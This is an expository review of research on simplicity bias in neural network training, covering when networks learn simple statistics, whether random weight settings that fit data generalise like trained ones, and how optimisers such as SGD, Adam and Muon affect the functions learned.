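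In text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) and pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams). Belrose and colleagues generated random text from these frequencies and tested Pythia on it, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and many saved checkpoints. The loss on this text reached a first low after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, then fell even lower. In the 12-billion-weight model, the later fall coincided with the model becoming able to learn from earlier tokens in the same sequence. A trained model can therefore do well on simple text because it has learned to recognise the pattern as it reads, which is more complicated than memorising a table of frequencies.

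Other studies of language models found a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier work by Chang and colleagues on five training runs of a model with 117 million weights. The model's predictions matched unigram frequencies most closely at first, then bigram frequencies, and so on up to sequences of at least five tokens.

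*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to interactions among tokens that need not be neighbours. A third-order interaction is a dependence among three tokens that no combination of pairwise interactions can reproduce. The team built restricted transformers whose depth limits the order of interaction to 3, 9 or 33, trained them on short children's stories, and used them to generate imitations of the stories. They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real stories and tested it on the imitations.

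The transformer's losses on all the imitations fell together until about step 6,000. The loss barely changed after 10,000 steps on the order-3 text and after 30,000 on the order-9 text, but it was still falling at 100,000 on the order-33 text. A small model that predicts the next token showed the same sequence, and its low-order losses levelled off within 500 steps. Rende and colleagues caution that their sampling method may have left some unwanted correlations in the imitations.

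A low-order predictor need not have low dimension. A table of pair frequencies for the 10,000 tokens in these experiments has 100 million entries, so a predictor of order two could depend on far more directions than a rule about three particular tokens. These results show that networks learn some simple statistics early, but they give little information about the dimension of what the networks learn.

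Some early knowledge survives as a component of the final model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that a single direction in the internal activity of released language models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, encodes unigram frequencies. It also found that this direction is absent from Pythia models at initialisation and forms within a few thousand steps. But a model that contains this simple predictor need not be simple overall.

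### How early simplicity persists or fades

With squared error, gradient descent stops at any perfect fit, because the gradient is zero when all the errors are zero. The order of learning therefore matters if a simple function fits all the data. Training that reaches this function first will stay there, as in the matrix-completion example, where it stops at a rank-one fit. If the simple function leaves errors, training continues and fits the slower modes too. With the usual classification loss, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so a network can keep changing, more and more slowly, even after it labels every training example correctly.

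Noisy labels usually prevent a simple function from fitting all the training data, but a model that fits them can still retain a simple part. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. In their setting, the first input equals the label (+1 or −1) for most examples and its opposite for the rest. One of the many other inputs, chosen at random, is 1, and the others are 0. Suppose that 10 of 100 training examples are noisy and that no two share the same random input. Gradient descent from zero weights then gives the first input a weight of 80/101, or about 0.79. To fit every example, it gives the random inputs weights of size about 0.21 for clean examples and 1.79 for noisy ones.

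The classifier has memorised every exception. A new example usually contains a random input that never appeared in training, so the classifier follows the first input and is right 90% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy. The function depends on one input direction throughout, like any linear function with one output, but it uses 101 inputs where one would generalise equally well. Training can therefore retain a simple component and still end at a function more complicated than the underlying pattern.

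Diffusion models are a larger-scale example of delay. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that these models begin to generate good images after a training time that does not depend on the number of training images. The time at which they begin to memorise grows in proportion to that number. Models trained beyond this point memorise strongly, so their earlier avoidance of memorisation was not a lasting preference. However, once the number of training images exceeds a threshold that depends on the model, overfitting disappears even with unlimited training.

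### The optimisation threshold

A similar threshold exists in a network simple enough to analyse. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied regression where the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. A wide enough network could fit the noise exactly, but with enough data, gradient flow from small initial weights does not, no matter how wide the network is or how long it trains.

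The cause is an early phase in which hidden units change direction but hardly grow. During this phase, the direction in which a unit with weights w turns depends on

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ

where the sum covers only the examples on which the unit is active. With few examples, different units are active on different subsets and can turn in many directions. If the inputs are perpendicular, the number of available directions grows as 2ⁿ. With many examples from a symmetric distribution and a linear target, D(w) is almost the same for every unit, because each half of the input space gives nearly the same average. Units with positive outgoing weights all turn toward this common direction, and units with negative ones turn away from it.

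The whole network then acts like two units, and its final output is

(β₊ · x)₊ − (−β₋ · x)₊

where (z)₊ is z if positive and 0 otherwise. The coefficients β₊ are the least-squares fit to the examples on which the true linear function is positive, and β₋ are the fit to the others. With plenty of data the two are nearly equal, so the function is nearly linear. It depends on at most two input directions. Some training error remains, but the network has reached a local minimum and no longer has units pointing in enough directions to fit the noise.

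The theorem requires at least on the order of d³ log d examples for d inputs. In experiments with five inputs, networks fitted the data perfectly up to about 3,000 examples and had a much higher test loss than least squares. Beyond that, they stopped fitting the noise, and their test loss came close to that of least squares. With ten inputs, the threshold was around 25,000, near the eightfold increase that cubic growth implies. The proof also assumes that no input is nearly at right angles to the true coefficients. Without this assumption in the experiments, a few stray units fitted a little of the noise.

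More training would not remove this simplicity, so it is not a delay. The network also fails to reach any perfect fit, so the simplicity is not an implicit bias in the usual sense of a preference among perfect fits. The result depends on ReLU units, since units with smooth activations can continue to cover all directions. Image classifiers that memorise random labels do not get stuck in this way, and Boursier and Flammarion note that perfect fits are much harder to reach in regression than in classification.

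### More data can favour complicated functions

In the optimisation-threshold example, more data leads to a simpler function because the true pattern is simple. More data can have the opposite effect when a complicated feature predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks behave as if they minimised a total description length:

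total cost = model cost + N × excess cost per label

A predictor can be scored by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the extra bits needed to encode N labels because it is imperfect. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per label, while a better feature takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 extra bits per label. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total until N = 900/0.2 = 4,500 examples, after which the better feature does.

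To test this, the team gave MNIST digits a colour and a small watermark, both related to the label, and trained networks to tell whether a digit was below or above five. Colour was a simple but unreliable shortcut, the digit's shape was more complicated, and the watermarks were highly predictive but came in many patterns that a network had to memorise. As the amount of training data grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermark in another. They switched with less data when colour was less reliable, and needed more data to switch when there were more watermark patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

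The prediction depends more on training than the formula suggests. Marty and colleagues estimated the model cost of each feature by training networks on that feature alone and adding up their excess loss on new labels until they had learned it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that a network learns from few examples, whatever its dimension. The results still support the theory, because the model costs measured separately predict which feature a network uses when it has several. But the networks shifted gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the formula implies a sudden switch.

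Adding data can also slow training, which is easy to mistake for a preference. Paren trained transformers for a fixed 10,000 steps to compute the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. More distinct examples sometimes led to lower final accuracy. Accuracy on the training examples was low too, so the networks had not finished learning and had not settled on a simpler rule. Increasing the steps in proportion to the data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Fully connected networks, by contrast, improved steadily with more data.

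### What networks remember and what they pass through

Long training does not necessarily erase the influence of the initial weights. Das and colleagues found a 26.5-point accuracy gap between small and large initial weights after 300 passes through the training set with low-learning-rate SGD, and the gap was essentially the same after 5,000 passes.

The explanation starts from a model whose output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the input. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so an initial imbalance never disappears. Other parts of the training procedure reduce it at different rates. Over K steps with learning rate η, batch size B and weight-decay strength λ, the effective time is Kη²/B for SGD's noise and Kηλ for weight decay. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, act faster, with an effective time of Kη.

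The networks' behaviour roughly followed these clocks. In the low-learning-rate runs with batches of 128, the noise clock had reached only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, so even the long run was short by this measure. With a larger learning rate and weak weight decay, the weight-decay clock reached 0.94 and 17.4 points of the gap remained. With stronger weight decay, it reached 4.7 and less than one point remained. Das and colleagues derived the clocks from simplified models and do not present them as theorems about deep networks.

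This memory is different from a preference for simplicity, because a network keeps the effects of its starting weights whether they help, as small weights do, or hurt, as large ones do. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than dimension, so it shows only that such effects can last.

A simple final function also does not imply that the network stayed simple during training. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) compared what a network needs to represent a function with what it needs to find that function through training. They measured effective width, the number of independent directions needed to approximate the responses of all hidden units to a chosen accuracy. For example, a thousand identical units have an effective width of one.

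Their main example is the product of k unknown inputs out of D, each +1 or −1. Once the relevant inputs are known, a number of units proportional to k can represent the product, however large D is. Before that, the gradient contains only a faint signal about which inputs matter. If training averages this signal over N new examples, theory gives the condition

N × effective width ≈ Dᵏ⁻¹

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For three relevant inputs out of 100, the right-hand side is 10,000. A network can meet the condition with many different units and little data, or with few and much more data.

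In small experiments with three relevant inputs out of 5 to 11, effective width sometimes rose during training before the network found its compact solution, but it rose little or not at all in networks with small initial weights. The sum of the effective width over all training steps was more consistent and grew roughly as D², as the theory predicts. The lower bounds assume an idealised learner with noisy gradients, and the width estimates are upper limits, so the experiments are more suggestive than conclusive. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that every simple solution is left over from a simple early phase of training.

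### How to tell delay from preference

The most direct test of whether the preference lasts is to hold the data and architecture fixed, train far past the point where the network fits the data, and measure the function's complexity on new inputs throughout. If complexity keeps rising, the early preference for simplicity only delayed a more complex function. This happens in the diffusion models that eventually memorise their training images.

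A flat curve is harder to interpret, since the slowest modes may not have had time to appear. Training would need to run for ten or a hundred times as long as the initial fit. The clocks that Das and colleagues propose suggest that counting passes through the data is not enough to measure that time. An experimenter would also have to vary the learning rate and weight decay, since a curve can stay flat just because training is barely changing the model. Weight decay also adds an explicit preference for small weights, which complicates the result.

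The data should also allow both a simple rule and a complicated one to fit every example. Morwani and colleagues built such data sets and found networks that ignored useful information outside a few directions. Repeating their swaps at intervals during a much longer run would show whether the networks eventually begin to use that information. Starting a network exactly at the complicated fit would not answer the question under squared error, because the gradient there is zero and plain gradient descent would stay there.

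## Is gradient descent needed, or would any network that fits do as well?

It is easier to detect whether gradient descent prefers some perfect fits to others by comparing the networks it finds with perfect fits that no training method has chosen. The simplest way to get such fits, called guess-and-check, is to redraw all of a network's weights at random until it labels every training example correctly. If the networks found this way generalise as well as trained ones, gradient descent adds little beyond fitting the data. If trained networks do better, gradient descent has a useful bias of its own.

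The volume hypothesis predicts the first outcome. It holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability of drawing one of them at random. This hypothesis is close to that of a biased parameter-function map, but it concerns test accuracy instead of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with an infinitely wide stand-in for random sampling, whereas guess-and-check uses networks of finite width.

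Testing this directly means drawing random networks until one fits the training labels, which becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random guesses match the labels of 16 examples from two classes about once in 65,000 attempts, and those of 32 examples about once in 4 billion. With ten classes, matching 30 examples takes about 10³⁰ attempts. A network that favours simple functions may need fewer, but direct tests are still limited to tiny training sets.

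### Tests with up to 32 examples

The hypothesis grew out of comparisons between optimisers. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two methods that do not follow the gradient. All thirteen generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimiser. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested several gradient-free optimisers, including guess-and-check. At the same normalised training loss, guess-and-check and SGD had similar test errors. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

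Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this similarity to the initial weights. In these ReLU networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies the outputs by ten without changing any predicted label. The scale of the weights therefore has no effect on guess-and-check, but it strongly affects SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs large. With the usual classification loss, an example classified correctly by a margin m contributes a gradient proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.27 for a margin of 1 and 0.00005 for a margin of 10, so training almost stopped once the network had fitted the labels.

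Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and another 2,000 with guess-and-check, using 16 images of zeros and sevens from MNIST. With the original initial weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With the standard scaling of initial weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's did not change. They also ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had found. Although these networks already fitted every training label, SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

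Peleg and Hein also criticised how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. Some normalisation is necessary, because larger weights can lower the loss without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which can greatly overstate how sensitive a network is to its input, especially if its layers are wide. For example, a 100-by-100 identity matrix leaves every input unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output they found at any training or test image. At a fixed loss, wider random networks generalised better under Chiang and colleagues' normalisation but worse under Peleg and Hein's.

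Plain test accuracy avoids the problem. By that measure, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guess-and-check gained almost nothing from width. Its chance of finding a fit did not change with width. Extra depth consistently hurt guess-and-check, and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. They found the same pattern in fully connected networks and small residual ones, and on photographs of birds and ships, but always with 32 or fewer training examples. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

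### Estimating volumes instead of sampling

Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a given energy, because the rarest arrangements almost never turn up in a random sample. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of their methods to a small fully connected network that had to separate two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. The method estimates entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training and test performance. Among settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

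*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four tasks by combining the method with simulated molecular motion. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did at least as well on new data as conventionally trained ones. The 2026 version in *npj Artificial Intelligence* adds that the advantage is greater in narrower networks.

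This supported the volume hypothesis on datasets too large for guess-and-check. The effect of width complicates this result. A narrower network has fewer spare weights and may have less room for bad fits, which could make random sampling look better than it would in a wide network.

### Counting binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes). Every weight was either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, and a volume is a count of settings. The base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper model had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider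 one had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights.

The goal is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. The Wang-Landau algorithm does this with a random walk through the weight settings. Each step flips a few weights, typically three to nine, and calculates the new scores A′ and Q′. The walk accepts the change with probability

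min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where g is the current estimate. If one pair of scores has 1,000 settings and another has 10, an ordinary random walk spends about 100 times as long at the first. Under this rule, the walk accepts only one in a hundred proposed moves from the rare pair to the common one, so it spends about equal time at both.

The true counts are unknown, so the algorithm starts every estimate at 1 and corrects the estimates as it goes. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current scores by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk has visited all pairs of scores about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and begins a new round. The logarithm of f starts at 1 and halves each time. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm reached 2⁻¹⁷, by which point a single step hardly changed the estimates.

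To save time, the experiments ran four or six walks at once on overlapping ranges of scores and let the walks swap networks. They covered only networks with at most five training errors and a window of about ten percentage points of test accuracy around the peak, so they could miss a second peak elsewhere. Even with these shortcuts, the runs with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours, and each walk took hundreds of millions of steps.

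Among networks with no training errors, the counts fell so steeply on either side of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near it, so Pakman and colleagues used the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. They also trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which stores real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute the output. The table gives test accuracy for random sampling, then for gradient descent on all the training examples at once.

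| Data set and model | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
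| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Random sampling is far more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing, so the architecture itself biases the network toward functions that generalise. Gradient descent is still more accurate in every case. For the base model on MNIST, its advantage falls from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The smallest advantage at 600 examples is 5.4 points, for the deeper model on Fashion-MNIST.

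The lead does not always shrink as the number of examples grows. For the deeper model on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. The increase may be noise, as the accuracy of gradient descent varied by about five points between runs. With small batches instead of the full training set, the lead also grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six rows. Full-batch training did at least as well as small batches in most cases, so the noise of SGD does not explain why gradient methods do better.

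Whether random sampling catches up with gradient descent as examples are added also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. In the base model on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. Between 30 and 600 examples, this ratio rises for all three models on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random sampling therefore catches up by both measures on Fashion-MNIST, but only in percentage points on MNIST.

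Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Their largest training set was only 1% of MNIST, so gradient descent's lead might disappear with ordinary amounts of data. They also found that typical fits became more alike in accuracy as the training set grew.

The earlier disagreement may be due to the number of spare weights as well as the amount of data. Yang and colleagues found that random sampling had a greater advantage in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of those earlier examples the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

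### Where width defeats random sampling

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width can be decisive in a simple model. They studied recovering a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. Guess-and-check draws these matrices at random until the product matches the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

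The paper's first theorem is that, as the inner width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing a single set of weights and ignoring the measurements. The theorem covers activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), which include tanh and no activation. In a two-layer linear model of width k, each entry of the product of the two weight matrices is a sum of k random terms. For large k, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others.

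The effect appears in the 2×2 matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, x), where x is unknown. In a very wide random product, the four entries are nearly independent, so keeping only the draws in which the first three are close to 1, 2 and 2 leaves x spread around zero, as before. A rank-one fit would make x equal to 4. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small weights recovers low-rank matrices in the two-layer linear case, given suitable measurements. Together, the two results prove that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation.

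For a linear model, the rank of the product of the weight matrices is a property of the function and not just of the weights, so this is one case where comparing gradient descent with typical fits is informative about dimension. Typical fits in a wide factorisation do not have low rank, and gradient descent generalises because it finds one that does. This supports the view that low rank comes from the dynamics of training.

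The second theorem reaches the opposite conclusion for depth. If the true matrix has rank one and the model is linear, the chance that guess-and-check generalises badly falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of layers. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, much like the Jacobian of the deep random networks that Haas and colleagues analysed. Here the architecture produces the low rank without gradient descent. However, the theorem assumes a rank-one target, which suits this bias.

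Experiments on five-by-five matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements, agreed with both theorems. In two-layer models, guess-and-check got worse as width increased until it was no better than chance, while gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh units. With width fixed at five, guess-and-check improved as the model grew to ten layers. Peleg and Hein, by contrast, saw depth do harm in image classifiers, so the effect of depth evidently depends on the task.

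The theorem about width does not carry over directly to images. Its proof treats each column of the matrix as a network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs are all perpendicular. In a very wide random network with these activation functions, the output for one such input gives no information about the output for another. But two photographs of a seven overlap heavily, so a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. Random sampling can therefore still generalise well in the infinitely wide networks that Mingard and colleagues used. The theorem also keeps the tolerance fixed as the width grows, which leaves open whether a stricter tolerance would help.

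### When a small network explains the data

For ReLU networks, there is a theorem in favour of random sampling. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a network of width W and depth D whose weights come uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data. They assumed that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also compute the true function. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most

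wdWD / n

where n is the number of examples. A prediction counts as wrong if it misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance.

The proof places the small network inside the large one. Strongly negative biases keep the remaining units inactive on every input, so the weights leaving those units can take any value without affecting the output. Between two hidden layers, only about wW of the W² weights have to stay within narrow ranges, which is 1% of them when w = 10 and W = 1,000. Because the other weights are free, this arrangement occupies a very large volume of weight space. Each additional example rules out a share of the networks that generalise badly, until most of the networks that still fit the data have this arrangement.

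The theorem is consistent with the result on wide factorisations, because Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed as the width grows, whereas this bound stays useful only if the number of examples grows with W. The bound is also loose. If a network with w = 10 and d = 3 can fit the data, the bound for a ten-layer network of width 1,000 requires more than 300,000 examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms, though this is still far fewer than the network's nine million weights.

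Madhow and Wang extend the result to training data with some wrong labels, which the network must also fit. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε in a deep enough network of width W. With a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because the error is a probability and can't exceed 1. Their argument also shows only that random fits agree with the true function on most inputs, not that they depend on few input directions, although a small network of width w does depend on at most w directions.

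### The volume around a trained network

For networks of ordinary size, researchers can only estimate the volume around one trained network at a time. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) does this for Pythia 31M, one of the smallest Pythia language models. It estimates a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that weights drawn at random from the model's initial distribution would land in the region around the trained model where predictions are almost the same as the trained model's.

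Scherlis and Belrose measured the region by moving away from the trained weights in a random direction until the predictions had changed by a set amount, then recording the distance r. In N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions. A few directions with unusually large r dominate this average, and a random sample almost always misses them, so the naive estimate is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they do not know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume. The figure for Pythia corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one. It is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for measuring how much a model has learned.

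The volume hypothesis compares fits with one another, so a tiny probability is not evidence against it. Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted the training data but generalised badly. By the end of training, it occupied a smaller volume than a normal network, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, its volume was larger, and the order reversed at about the time it began to overfit.

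They think training is unlikely to sample fits in exact proportion to their volume. They prefer a weaker version, in which training reaches each separate low-loss region with probability roughly proportional to its volume, but does not sample points within a region this way.

A poisoned network is worse than an ordinary one, so it tests only half of the hypothesis. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) studied better networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on different amounts of data from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured the volume around each one using only the training loss on a small subset. All the networks fitted that subset. Those trained on more data generalised much better but occupied less volume than networks trained on the subset alone.

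So with little data, fits that generalise well exist but occupy little volume. Adding examples shrank nearly all the regions, but the larger ones, where fits generalise poorly, shrank faster, so the better fits took up a larger share of the volume. This would explain why the typical fit improves with more data, as it did for the binary networks. Volume is very sensitive to width, since in 100,000 dimensions a region that is 0.1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³ times the volume.

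The pattern did not always hold. In a spiral classification task and in modular arithmetic, training sometimes found fits with less volume than those from larger data sets. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions could together have more volume than a few large ones, and that measurements around single networks would miss this. This also makes the hypothesis harder to refute with this method.

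### Typical fits and low dimension

These studies suggest that gradient descent accounts for some, but not all, of the generalisation in neural networks. Random fits do much better than chance in several architectures. They generally matched or beat trained networks in the tasks that Yang and colleagues studied, but not in the image classifiers of Peleg and Hein or of Pakman and colleagues. However, nearly all the evidence concerns test accuracy. A random fit could match a trained network's accuracy while depending on far more input directions, or be less accurate while depending on fewer.

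One experiment comes close to testing dimension. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 67 from half of the possible sums. One network was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The other was obtained by Wang-Landau sampling, which selected a network typical of those with its training loss. Both networks had the same overall weight size and labelled every test sum correctly.

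Their weights were very different. The team measured effective rank by the entropy of the singular values, as Huh and colleagues had done for embeddings. The effective rank of the matrix that computes the attention queries was 2.2 in the trained network and 96.8 in the sampled one. For the first matrix of the fully connected part, the values were 48.1 and 116.1. The input embeddings differed little, at 63.8 and 68.7. A 128-by-128 matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has an effective rank of about 103, so the sampled query matrix was close to random.

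Training therefore gave the attention and fully connected layers a much lower rank than sampling did. Weight decay is unlikely to be the reason, because the team rescaled all the weights to a fixed overall size after each step, which undoes any uniform shrinking. The low rank was not obviously useful. When the networks also had to memorise 500 random examples, the trained network's accuracy on the original test sums fell to about 75%, while the sampled network's stayed at about 95%.

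But the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and it measures the networks' weights rather than the functions they compute. Both networks gave the same answers to the test sums, so the difference in rank did not reflect a difference in what they had learned about addition. The comparison is evidence that AdamW favours low-rank weights in this architecture, but it does not show whether gradient descent favours functions that depend on few input directions.

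The density curves for binary networks don't measure how many dimensions random fits occupy in prediction space either. They show that random fits become more similar in accuracy as the amount of data increases, but two networks that are both 75% accurate can make mistakes on different images.

Researchers could test this directly on the data sets that Morwani and colleagues built, by counting how many input directions random fits and trained networks with the same architecture depend on. If both depended on few directions, the architecture would be enough to explain the preference, but if only the trained networks did, the preference would have to come from gradient descent. None of the experiments with guess-and-check or Wang-Landau sampling described here made that measurement.

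## Does the choice of optimiser change the bias?

If gradient descent accounts for part of the bias, as the comparisons with random fits suggest, a different update rule should change it. Most of the research compares SGD, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from the weights, with three other rules:
- **Adam** keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, it becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.
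- **Muon** averages recent gradients, then sets all the nonzero singular values of the resulting matrix to about 1 and keeps its singular directions. With no averaging and singular values of exactly 1, it is called spectral gradient descent.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** moves the weights a small distance ρ up the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

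### Two modes under Muon

Take a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, where the input-target correlation has singular values 10 and 1. When the weights are near zero, the gradient for each layer has singular values in the same 10 to 1 ratio, so gradient descent moves the first mode ten times as fast. By the logistic equation for this network, if both modes start at a strength of 0.001, they reach half their final strengths at t = 0.46 and t = 3.45. At t = 1 the strengths are 10.0 and 0.007, so the network's map is almost exactly rank one.

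Spectral gradient descent replaces 10 and 1 with 1 and 1. Every weight then grows at the same constant speed, so each mode's strength grows roughly as t² until it reaches its target. The weaker mode reaches its target at about t = 1, and the stronger one at about t = 3.1. At t = 1 both strengths are about 1, so the map has two equally strong directions and is never close to rank one.

Both methods end at the same map, because only one map fits the data. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for a one-layer linear model of classes with unequal frequencies. Gradient descent learned the common classes first, while spectral gradient descent learned all classes at the same rate and so had a lower class-balanced loss if training stopped early. In these examples, Muon removes a delay but doesn't change the final function. It can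 do so only if several functions fit the data.

### Muon and shared structure

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, built tasks that a network can fit in several ways. In one, a linear network translates between seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the correct output for a number is always the same vector. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of sources. The network can learn one shared rule of rank 4 or memorise each pairing in its 64-by-64 shared layer.

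SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD had a shared layer with a rank of about 4, and it was also correct on pairings it had never seen. The network trained with spectral gradient descent had a shared layer with a much higher effective rank, and it failed on those pairings. Further training could not have closed this gap, since neither network had any error left to correct. In this task, SGD therefore produced a lasting bias toward low rank, which helped the network generalise to new pairings.

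A small transformer with two layers of two attention heads each gave a similar result. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on the unseen step. The SGD-trained model had weights close to low rank and relied more on one head, while the Muon-trained model used its heads more equally. Dragutinović and colleagues also proved that, for linear attention with an aligned initialisation, gradient descent learns one head at a time and spectral gradient descent learns all heads together.

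Their third task shows that the simpler solution is not always the better one. They added a single bright pixel to each MNIST digit, with its position indicating the label, and trained a convolutional network. On test images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. As the pixel's intensity increased, SGD lost its advantage in recognising digits without the pixel, and eventually Muon did better. They attribute this to SGD concentrating on whichever feature is stronger in the data, while Muon learns both. That would also explain the results of Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues on coloured digits, where colour dominated the spectrum and Muon did better on digits in unusual colours, especially early in training.

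Geometry can matter even when the labels are noisy. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses matrix-shaped inputs, each made of a low-rank signal plus a rank-one disturbance unique to that example. A classifier can use these disturbances to memorise wrong labels. In the paper's simulation, each of 100 labels had a 45% chance of being wrong. When all the disturbances shared one singular direction, spectral gradient descent generalised almost perfectly, while gradient descent performed close to chance. When the disturbances pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better. The paper also proves that a single spectral step can fit all the noisy labels and still generalise well, but that further training moves toward a worse solution.

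### Adam and bent boundaries

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with SGD in *The Rich and the Simple*, using a measure closer to the number of input directions. In their synthetic task, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary is bent and depends on both coordinates. They proved that gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network turns every hidden unit toward the horizontal axis, so the boundary is straight and the function depends on one input direction. Sign descent turns the units in three directions, so the function depends on two input directions.

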